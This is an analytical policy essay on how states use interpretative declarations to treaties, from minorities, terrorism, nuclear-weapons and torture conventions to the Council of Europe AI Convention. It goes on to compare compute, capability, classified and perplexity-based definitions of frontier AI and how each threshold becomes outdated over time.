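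The declarations did not settle whom the convention protects. They are a fairly good guide to which groups a government will accept as national minorities, and Denmark and Germany have defended theirs for more than twenty years. But the declarations have not produced a common definition, and the Advisory Committee still asks about other groups.

Practice has sometimes changed while the declaration stayed the same, as with Danes without German citizenship. This makes a declaration more workable as society changes, but less reliable as a statement of who has rights. Someone who read only Germany's declaration would wrongly conclude that a Danish citizen in Germany could not benefit from the Convention.

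| Test | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear enough to apply | Usually for lists, less often for criteria | Denmark's declaration names one group. Germany and the Advisory Committee disagree about whether the Yenish fit Germany's criteria. |
| The same for all parties | No | Roma who are citizens have the convention's rights in Germany but not in Denmark. Czechia includes Vietnamese and Georgians. |
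| Accepted by other parties and monitors | Only partly | No party has formally objected to a particular declaration, but the committee has questioned Denmark's scope since 2000 and Germany's since 2002. |
| Workable as facts change | Poorly, unless practice departs from the text | Denmark and Germany have kept their declarations from the 1990s. Germany has relaxed its citizenship condition for Danes without revising the text. |

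## How have scope declarations fared in other treaties, including the first AI treaty?

Under the Minorities Convention, governments declared different definitions and the other parties mostly kept quiet. Declarations about the scope of other treaties have had mixed results. When Pakistan tried to narrow a treaty against terrorist bombings in 2002, 22 governments protested. Eight NATO members declared nearly identical readings of a treaty on the laws of war, and nobody objected. The United States attached its own definition of mental suffering to the treaty against torture, and its lawyers later relied on that definition when they approved waterboarding. The AI Convention defines its central term for all parties, and their declarations instead cover how each will deal with private companies.

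### Pakistan's exception for armed struggles

The International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1997, has 170 parties. They must criminalize bombing public places, government buildings, transport or infrastructure with intent to kill, seriously injure or cause extensive destruction, and must either prosecute or extradite suspects. Article 5 requires them to ensure that such acts are "under no circumstances justifiable" on political, ideological, ethnic, religious or similar grounds.

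Pakistan had tried to change the text during negotiations. According to the United Nations' *Measures to Eliminate International Terrorism* (1997), Pakistan proposed adding a paragraph to the preamble that would have upheld the legitimacy of struggles against colonial rule and foreign occupation. It also wanted to delete the provisions that exclude the official activities of states' armed forces from the treaty, but those provisions stayed in.

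When Pakistan acceded in August 2002, it declared that "nothing in this Convention shall be applicable to struggles, including armed struggle", for self-determination against foreign occupation or domination. It called this an interpretation and argued that self-determination is a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that any treaty conflicting with it is void.

The United Nations' record for the International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings lists objections to Pakistan's declaration from 19 states, including India, Israel, Japan and the United States. Most of them argued that the declaration was in fact a reservation because it unilaterally limited the treaty's scope. They considered it contrary to the treaty's purpose of suppressing terrorist bombings "irrespective of where they take place and of who carries them out". Moldova, Russia and Poland sent similar protests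 more than a year after Pakistan joined.

Pakistan could have argued that its declaration changed very little. The declaration referred to struggles "in accordance with the rules of international law", so it might have excluded only lawful uses of force. But Pakistan did not explain which bombings it had in mind, and Sweden complained that the declaration did not specify how far it departed from the treaty. The objecting states could also cite Article 5, which explicitly rules out political justifications. The Minorities Convention has no comparable provision on citizenship or length of residence that governments could have cited against Estonia or Denmark.

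None of the 19 states refused to have the treaty in force with Pakistan. Finland, Ireland and Sweden stated that it would apply between them and Pakistan without the declaration, the same result the European Court of Human Rights reached in *Belilos*. A party could in principle test this under Article 20, which allows disputes to go to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice. India and the United States opted out of that article when they joined, but Pakistan did not. No state seems to have used Article 20 in a dispute over the declaration.

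Pakistan has kept both the declaration and the position behind it despite the objections. In 2005 its delegation argued that a legal definition of terrorism must leave out "the struggle of a people for self-determination", according to *Sixth Committee Speeches & Interventions*, from the Pakistan Mission to the UN. The Mission took the same position in 2010 on a proposed general treaty against terrorism. The objections did, however, make it impossible to present Pakistan's reading as generally accepted.

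When Belgium ratified the treaty in 2005, it reserved the right to refuse extradition "in exceptional circumstances" for offences it regarded as political. Canada, Germany, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States objected, and Belgium withdrew the reservation in January 2008. The treaty record does not include a reason for the withdrawal, so the objections may not have caused it.

### Wider readings and unexplained silences

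Egypt tried to widen the scope of the same treaty. Article 19(2) exempts the official activities of armed forces where other rules of international law govern them. Egypt ratified the treaty in 2005 but accepted this exemption only as long as the forces "do not violate the rules and principles of international law". Under that reading, soldiers of any country who broke the laws of war could be guilty of terrorist bombing.

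France, Italy and Spain objected to Egypt's reading. Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States replied that Egypt could apply it to its own forces but not to theirs. Canada and Russia made the same point in 2006.

The United Nations lists no objections to some of the declarations about what a term covers. The United States and Singapore each declared, in the same words, that "armed conflict" in Article 19 does not include riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence". Germany and Israel each declared that a state's "military forces" can include its police. These four declarations address borderline cases of a term and do not conflict with another article of the treaty.

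However, silence is poor evidence of agreement. In 2003 Malaysia declared that its authorities could decide not to prosecute a suspect whom they were dealing with under national security and preventive detention laws. Germany and the Netherlands objected that this made the treaty subject to Malaysian law in a way that was not clearly defined. Four years later, with the treaty unchanged, Singapore made the same declaration in almost identical words, and no state is recorded as objecting. Germany and the Netherlands may not have noticed Singapore's declaration, or may not have thought another objection was worth the trouble.

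### Nuclear weapons and the laws of war

Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, expanded the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting victims of war. It restricts attacks that endanger civilians and bans methods of warfare expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. A nuclear explosion could breach both kinds of rules, but the protocol does not mention nuclear weapons.

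When it signed in 1977, and again when it ratified in January 1998, the United Kingdom stated its understanding that "the rules introduced by the Protocol apply exclusively to conventional weapons". It added that these rules did not regulate or prohibit the use of nuclear weapons. According to Hansard (1998), the government drew Parliament's attention to this statement in particular.

Julie Gaudreau, a former member of the Red Cross's legal advisory service, surveyed all such statements in *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions* (2003) and counted nine states that had mentioned nuclear weapons when they ratified. Eight of them used more or less the same terms: Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. All eight belong to NATO, which relies partly on nuclear weapons for its defence.

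The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* reproduces most of the declarations. Germany and Italy declared that the rules on weapons "were intended to apply exclusively to conventional weapons". Belgium and France relied on the negotiating history, and France cited the draft that the International Committee of the Red Cross had prepared for the 1974–1977 conference. Ireland, which is not in NATO, declared instead that nuclear weapons "remain subject to existing rules of international law" even if the protocol does not directly govern them.

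It is unclear whether the eight statements are reservations. In April 1986 a member of the House of Lords asked which states had made reservations excluding nuclear weapons. A minister replied that the government had "no record of any reservation which relates to nuclear weapons" (Hansard, 1986). The United Kingdom had made its statement nine years earlier, and Italy had made one six weeks before. The minister's answer makes most sense if the government regarded such statements as interpretation. But *The Geneva Conventions Act (First Protocol) Order 1998* (1998), which certified the British statements for domestic purposes, refers to them collectively as "reservations and declarations".

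The eight states share a reading, and it has lasted. France used the same formula when it ratified the Statute of the International Criminal Court in 2000. It declared that part of the article on war crimes relates "solely to conventional weapons", according to *The French "Interpretative Declaration" Regarding Nuclear Weapons*, a page by LCNP, a group of lawyers opposed to nuclear weapons.

It is harder to argue that all parties share this reading. The protocol had 160 parties when Gaudreau wrote, and 151 of them had ratified without making a statement about nuclear weapons. These included Denmark, Greece, Iceland and Luxembourg, which are in NATO, and China, which has nuclear weapons. Gaudreau found that no party had objected to any reservation to the protocol, and regretted this because objections would have helped to show which statements were acceptable. If the eight statements are only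 interpretative, the other parties' silence does not amount to approval.

The agreed formula also leaves open which of the protocol's rules were new. It covers only the rules that the protocol introduced, so older customary rules still apply to nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice confirmed in a 1996 advisory opinion that these customary rules cover all weapons, and saw no need to decide whether the protocol's new rules did too. Two governments could therefore use identical words and still disagree about which rules those words cover.

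States' statements on Article 44 of the protocol, which concerns guerrilla fighters, also came close to a common reading. The article lets fighters who cannot distinguish themselves from civilians keep combatant status if they carry their weapons openly at certain times. Gaudreau counted ten states that limited this rule to occupied territory and wars of self-determination, and thought their reading matched what the negotiators had intended. The Dutch statement in the treaty record does not contain this limit, so the total may be nine. Japan adopted the same reading as these states when it joined in 2004.

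Italy and Spain limited the special rule to occupied territory. A guerrilla in a war of self-determination who hides among civilians in an area that no foreign army occupies could still qualify as a combatant under Canada's reading, but the special rule would not apply under Italy's. Canada and Italy agree about most of the article, but this difference could decide whether a captured fighter becomes a prisoner of war or a criminal defendant.

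### Mental suffering in the Convention against Torture

The 1984 Convention against Torture defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe pain or suffering, "whether physical or mental", for purposes such as obtaining information, by an official or with an official's consent. But it does not specify when mental suffering is severe.

The United States supplied an explanation when it ratified in October 1994. In what it called an understanding, it declared that mental pain or suffering means "prolonged mental harm" resulting from one of four causes:

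- inflicting or threatening severe physical pain;
- using or threatening to use mind-altering drugs or similar procedures;
- threatening imminent death;
- threatening to do any of these things to another person.

Congress put nearly the same wording into the federal law against torture committed abroad.

The Netherlands replied in 1996 that this understanding appeared to restrict the treaty's definition and had no effect on American obligations. Sweden said more generally that the American understandings did not relieve the United States of its responsibilities under the treaty. Most other parties did not react.

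The wording became important in August 2002, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel secretly advised the Central Intelligence Agency on interrogating a detainee, Abu Zubaydah. The office accepted that waterboarding, which makes a person feel that they are drowning, was a threat of imminent death, one of the four causes. But it did not expect the harm to be prolonged, so it concluded that the technique was not torture under the federal law. If that law had used the treaty's own words, the office would have had to consider whether the suffering was severe, however long it lasted.

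On the same day, John Yoo, a lawyer in that office, advised the White House that interrogation methods allowed by the federal law would not breach the treaty either. He reasoned that the understanding had worked as a valid reservation. This gave the understanding more force than its title suggested, since a mere interpretation could not have narrowed American obligations.

In 2006 the Committee against Torture, the independent experts who monitor the treaty, rejected the American reading and recommended that the United States treat acts causing severe mental suffering as torture however long the suffering lasts. In January 2009 President Obama barred interrogators from relying on the Justice Department's earlier advice. But the understanding is still on the treaty record, and its wording remains in the federal law. Other states' disagreement had little influence on the American lawyers, who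 were applying a definition that Congress had adopted.

### The AI Convention: one definition, two options for companies

The negotiators of the AI Convention agreed on a definition. Under Article 2, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from the input it receives how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. They took this from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which had revised its own definition in November 2023. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), they wanted terms that matched other international texts and would remain valid as technology changed.

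Parties may specify the treaty's definition of AI systems further in their own law, but "without limiting its scope". A government could therefore publish a list of typical AI systems to help its officials, but it could not use the list to exclude other systems. Article 34 also prohibits reservations, except one available to federal states. The definition covers both a simple program that learns to filter spam and the most capable models, so it does not help identify frontier AI systems.

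The treaty gives parties more choice about companies. Under Article 3, they must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, they must "address risks and impacts" either by applying the treaty's main obligations, in Chapters II to VI, or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time. The drafters expected parties that chose other measures to develop their approach over time.

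The treaty is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, counting the European Union as one. Albania was the most recent to sign, on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories include the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, but not China.

Only the European Union has ratified the first AI treaty, on 15 May 2026, according to a Council of Europe notice (2026). To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, and then a waiting period of at least three months. So even if four more states had ratified immediately after October, it could not have been in force by early December.

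Three signatories have made declarations, and none of them concerns the definition of an AI system:

| Declaration | Choice for private actors | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Norway (on signing, September 2024) | Will apply Chapters II to VI to "activities of private actors" | Which Norwegian laws will do this |
| Ukraine (on signing, May 2025) | Will take "other appropriate measures" | What the measures are |
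| European Union (on ratifying, May 2026) | Will apply Chapters II to VI through its AI Act, to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union | Whether this covers every stage of a system's life |

Ukraine and the European Union also made declarations about territory. Ukraine's excludes areas under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains control of them.

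Suppose a private bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan. If the AI treaty were in force and Norway, the European Union and Ukraine had all ratified it, Norway and the EU would have to apply its main obligations to the bank, and the EU has named the law it would use. Ukraine would have to address the risks, but other governments could not tell from its declaration whether that meant legislation, guidance or a voluntary code. Ukraine's declaration meets the formal requirement by repeating the treaty's second option, but it is less useful for the "legal certainty and transparency" that the drafters wanted from these statements.

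Like the United Kingdom's approach to national minorities, the European Union's declaration ties a treaty obligation to domestic legislation. But the British government used a race relations law to decide who had rights under the treaty, whereas the European Union mainly uses the AI Act to carry out obligations it has accepted. If the Union later weakened the AI Act, it would still have declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI.

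The exact reach of that promise is less certain, because the treaty covers AI systems from design to retirement, while the declaration refers to placing them on the market, making them available and using them. The declaration might therefore not cover a company that is still developing a system. This may not matter much in practice, since Article 3 already exempts most research and development on systems not yet available for use.

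The treaty's largest exclusions do not depend on declarations. Article 3 lets every party leave out activities that protect its national security interests, and the treaty does not cover national defence. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Berlin policy institute GPPi, concludes that the compromises on national security and the private sector will probably make the treaty less effective, but that compromise also made it easier for more countries to join. The declarations do not fully show how far the treaty's scope varies, because a government can use the security exclusion without announcing it.

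It is too early to judge how well this system works, because no state has ratified the treaty and 18 signatories have yet to make a declaration. Nobody has objected to the three declarations made so far. Norway and Ukraine chose different options, but their choices do not conflict, because the treaty offers both.

### What brought states together or divided them

States seem most likely to converge on a reading that the negotiators had in mind. Belgium and France could cite the drafting history for their view of nuclear weapons, and Gaudreau thought the majority reading of the guerrilla rule reflected what the conference intended. Pakistan's declaration, by contrast, contradicted Article 5 and revived an argument Pakistan had already made during the negotiations. The drafters of the Minorities Convention left states no common understanding of "national minority" to converge on.

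A shared interest also helps states adopt similar wording. The eight NATO states wanted to keep their nuclear strategy outside the protocol's new rules, and they had a British text from 1977 to follow. The text alone was probably not enough. Every party to the Minorities Convention could have copied the Parliamentary Assembly's definition, but the same wording would hardly have suited both Denmark and Latvia.

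Governments are more likely to object when a declaration could harm their interests. A state might want Pakistan to extradite a bomber, and Egypt's reading could have exposed foreign soldiers to prosecution. Hardly any government loses anything when another state leaves out a minority. The Netherlands and Sweden are exceptions, since they responded to the American understanding on torture despite having little direct interest of their own. Objections do not necessarily produce agreement. Pakistan and the United States both kept their readings, and American officials acted on theirs.

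The AI Convention handles disagreement by listing the permitted choices in advance. This limits how far the parties can differ, but negotiators first have to agree on the options. The Convention gives parties a choice only on how to deal with companies, and uses a single definition of an AI system for all of them.

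## How do laws and international texts define frontier AI now?

The AI Convention defines only AI systems in general, so it offers little help to a government that wants to declare what "frontier AI" means. Several other definitions exist, but they use different measures. Most laws go by how much computation was used to train a model, while international declarations go by how it compares with the best models available. The US government has its own threshold, which it keeps secret. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another measure, based on how well a model predicts text.

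The vocabulary is unsettled too. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, lists 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, and notes that people often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably. It also warns that courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean. Treaty interpretation also starts from ordinary meaning.

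In ordinary use, "frontier AI" means the best models at the moment. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) counted seven frontier models in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The OpenAI model was GPT-5.5, but by November the company had reached GPT-6.2, so a list of names would have been out of date within six months.

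### Training compute

Legislators like training compute because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training a model. The amounts involved are hard to picture. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at a standard level of precision. At that constant speed, one chip would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so developers use many thousands of chips at once.

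The European Union's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is difficult to measure, the act presumes that a model qualifies once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results, the size of the model and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

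California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. Both laws make compute part of the definition itself, not just evidence of capability. Sexton points out that neither law includes an explicit power, like the EU's, to designate models on other grounds. If a developer built the world's best model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, the Commission could still bring it under the AI Act, but it would not be a frontier model under California's law.

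Other countries have chosen figures close to the American one. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, reports that South Korea uses roughly 10²⁶ operations as a reference point and that a framework from China's standards committee TC260 sets a special tier near that level. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill released in June 2026, has a comparable threshold. The article describes a "rough consensus" and reports that the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, has proposed an international reference band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. Under the proposal, a model in the band would also need capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art.

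This consensus is looser than it looks from the similar numbers. South Korea considers capability and social impact alongside compute, the American bill is only a draft, and the EU's threshold is ten times lower. Governments also attach different consequences to their thresholds, and a government may accept a threshold for a reporting duty but reject the same one for a ban.

The lowest thresholds come from a proposed ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers AI much smarter than humans a likely cause of human extinction. Their draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.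 Smaller runs would need neither.

The upper threshold is a hundredth of California's and would cover models that were never at the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1. They set the threshold low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they consider a threshold that is too high much worse than one that is too low.

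The draft also prohibits groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about a week and the ban threshold of 10²⁴ in about two years.

A compute threshold also needs rules for counting operations. A related draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It counts the operations performed or their equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot shrink its total by switching to less precise arithmetic. It also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs, as training. SB 53 likewise adds the compute used in later training to that of the original run. If two countries both declared a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but only one counted later training, some models would exceed the threshold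 in that country but not in the other.

### Developer size

California's SB 53 considers both training compute and the developer's revenue. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer, but the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a spending threshold instead of a revenue threshold, and covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute. Later amendments moved it towards California's approach.

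A size test protects start-ups and universities from rules written for large companies. But it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and it would work badly in a treaty. Government laboratories and military programmes may have no revenue, yet they are among the developers that other states would most want an agreement to cover.

### Capability relative to the best models

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also included narrow systems with similarly dangerous capabilities in the definition. In May 2024, companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul used nearly the same definition but left out "today's".

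The word "today" makes the Bletchley text ambiguous. If it means November 2023, the standard is fixed at about the level of GPT-4, and many ordinary models now meet it. If it means whenever someone applies the definition, only a few models do. The second reading fits the idea of a frontier better, and the Seoul wording points towards it, but a lawyer could argue for either in a dispute.

Under the moving version of the definition, a model stops being frontier AI when a better one appears, even though it has not become any safer. A model that could help someone break into a power grid in 2026 could still do so in 2028, when it might be far behind the leading models. Taken literally, the definition also excludes a model just short of the best one, so governments would have to decide how close to the best a model must be, and on which tests.

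A definition could also compare AI with people instead of with other models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It defines artificial superintelligence by its ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test for that ability, the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. Like the EU, its drafters start from a capability but rely on something they can count.

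### A threshold the government keeps secret

The United States has an official category of frontier model, but its boundary is not public. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to develop a classified process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order's Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order creates no licensing requirement.

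The order itself does not define the term, and narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The officials had until 1 August to finish the details. They finalised the framework that month but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to release it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed the models the framework covers among the unknowns.

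Some secrecy is reasonable, because published tests of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. But developers also need to know whether the rules apply to them. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified and publishing a simpler screen, based on compute or capability, that officials could update.

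Another government would have more trouble with this definition than an American company would, because the company can at least ask officials about its own model. If the United States declared that "frontier AI" in a treaty meant its covered frontier models, the other parties could not tell what it had promised. The category also depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking might fall outside it.

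### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss is the average of −log *p* over a test text:

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Perplexity is eᴸ when L is computed with the natural logarithm, so lower values of either are better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

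Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which also published the company's own loss figures. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began resolving open mathematical problems. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

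Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not a proposed limit, so governments have no figure to copy yet.

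Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and can add a great deal of capability. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

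A limit on loss alone could therefore push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. OpenAI's models also suggest that such a limit could miss new capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar pretraining scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If governments had set a limit slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023, GPT-5.2 might not have reached it.

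Companies' scores are also hard to compare, partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token (Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77, and the second model looks far more advanced. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the scores would still be hard to compare because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code.

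Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for additions that could answer most of these objections, but verification would still be difficult. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, whereas Kaplan suggested evaluators working inside the companies. A treaty based on perplexity would need at least a common test text that no developer had used in training, and inspectors who could test unreleased models on it.

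### The thresholds side by side

| Text | What it measures | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capability, presumed from compute | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Binding law |
| California's SB 53 | Compute, then developer size | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Binding state law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Compute, then developer size | More than 10²⁶ operations | Binding state law |
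| South Korea's AI Framework Act and decree | Compute, capability and social impact | Roughly 10²⁶ operations | Binding law |
| China's TC260 framework | Advanced systems, with compute as a marker | Near 10²⁶ operations | Standards committee's framework |
| Great American AI Act | Compute | Comparable to 10²⁶ operations | Draft bill |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Compute | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring from 10²² to 10²⁴ | Proposal |
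| Bletchley and Seoul texts | Capability relative to the most advanced models | No number | Not binding |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability | Classified | Voluntary for developers |
| OpenAI's proposal | Perplexity and other measurements | No limit set | Proposal |

### Why each measure ages

Governments have had trouble with fixed computing thresholds before. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it first defined as machines capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* reports that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade because ordinary computers kept getting faster. The controls still became less and less effective.

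Training compute becomes outdated as a measure for a slightly different reason. Developers find better algorithms and data, so they can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* calls this an increase in "software efficiency". In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to fourteen months.

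Suppose a treaty sets a line at 10²⁶ operations, and a model trained with exactly that amount has a capability the parties consider dangerous. If the compute required halves every *h* months, the amount that gives the same capability after *t* months is:

C(t) = 10²⁶ ÷ 2^(t/h)

At one halving every eight months, the required compute falls to an eighth in two years. A developer could then build an equally capable model with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations and stay well below the threshold.

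| Halving time | Gain in efficiency over two years | Compute for the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.3 times | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 8 times | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 months | 28 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |

At the central rate, the model would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 27 months. To keep covering the same capability, the parties would have to divide their threshold by eight every two years.

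These figures probably understate the current pace because the estimate uses data that end in 2023 and covers text prediction, so it leaves out most of the gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Larger training runs may account for some of that acceleration, so efficiency gains may not have sped up as much.

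The same arithmetic applies to the ban drafted by Scher and colleagues. At the central rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would match the original DeepSeek-R1, which took four times as much compute, after sixteen months. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit to become more capable, perhaps much more, before any agreement takes effect, so their draft also restricts research into better training methods. This is drastic, but a compute limit can cap capability only if efficiency stops improving or the limit keeps falling.

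A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Sexton cites Epoch AI's count of at least 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, and its projections of 357 above that threshold and 239 above 10²⁶ by 2030. If only a handful of companies lead the field then, as now, most models above either threshold will not be frontier models in the ordinary sense. A fixed threshold therefore excludes efficient new models and includes large ones that have fallen behind. Legislators concerned about danger should worry more about the exclusions, while the inclusions should matter more to those who want to spare ordinary developers.

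The other measures age in their own ways:

- **Developer size.** Inflation and growth push more companies over a fixed revenue figure, while better algorithms let small companies build models that once required a large one.
- **Relative capability.** The wording stays current but the standard rises with every new model. Since progress has accelerated, a given model now drops out of the definition sooner.
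- **Official designation.** Officials can adjust a secret threshold whenever they like, so it need not go out of date. Outsiders cannot see whether anyone has adjusted it.
- **Perplexity.** Better pretraining methods lower a model's loss, so a limit on loss catches efficiency gains that a compute line misses. It goes out of date when capability comes from later training, or when a company changes its tokens or test text.

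Perplexity therefore works better than compute for the problem in the calculation above. It is less suited to the growth of reinforcement learning, because a threshold that counts all training compute at least includes the later stages of training.

### What states have agreed internationally

The Bletchley Declaration is still the most important international text that defines "frontier AI", because both the United States and China joined it. It is a political statement that creates no legal duties. At Seoul in 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which the risks of frontier models would be severe without safeguards. China did not sign that statement, which is also not binding. Companies also made voluntary commitments at Seoul.

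The EU AI Act, which applies in 27 countries, comes closest to a binding multinational definition of frontier AI. However, it does not use "frontier AI" as a legal term, and it is EU legislation, not a treaty that other states can join.

International meetings in 2026 have not produced a binding definition of frontier AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 193 UN member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. A UN scientific panel presented its first report there, but the panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027. Also in July 2026, 29 countries at a conference in Shanghai signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. China proposed the organization, and Chinese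 officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and, "where appropriate", outside testing. The Paris Call has no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

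Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments have not yet agreed to negotiate a treaty in response.

American companies have also made promises to their own government, but these are not an agreement between states. Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying that AI companies agreed under "White House Accords" to establish safety standards, and that perplexity could help.

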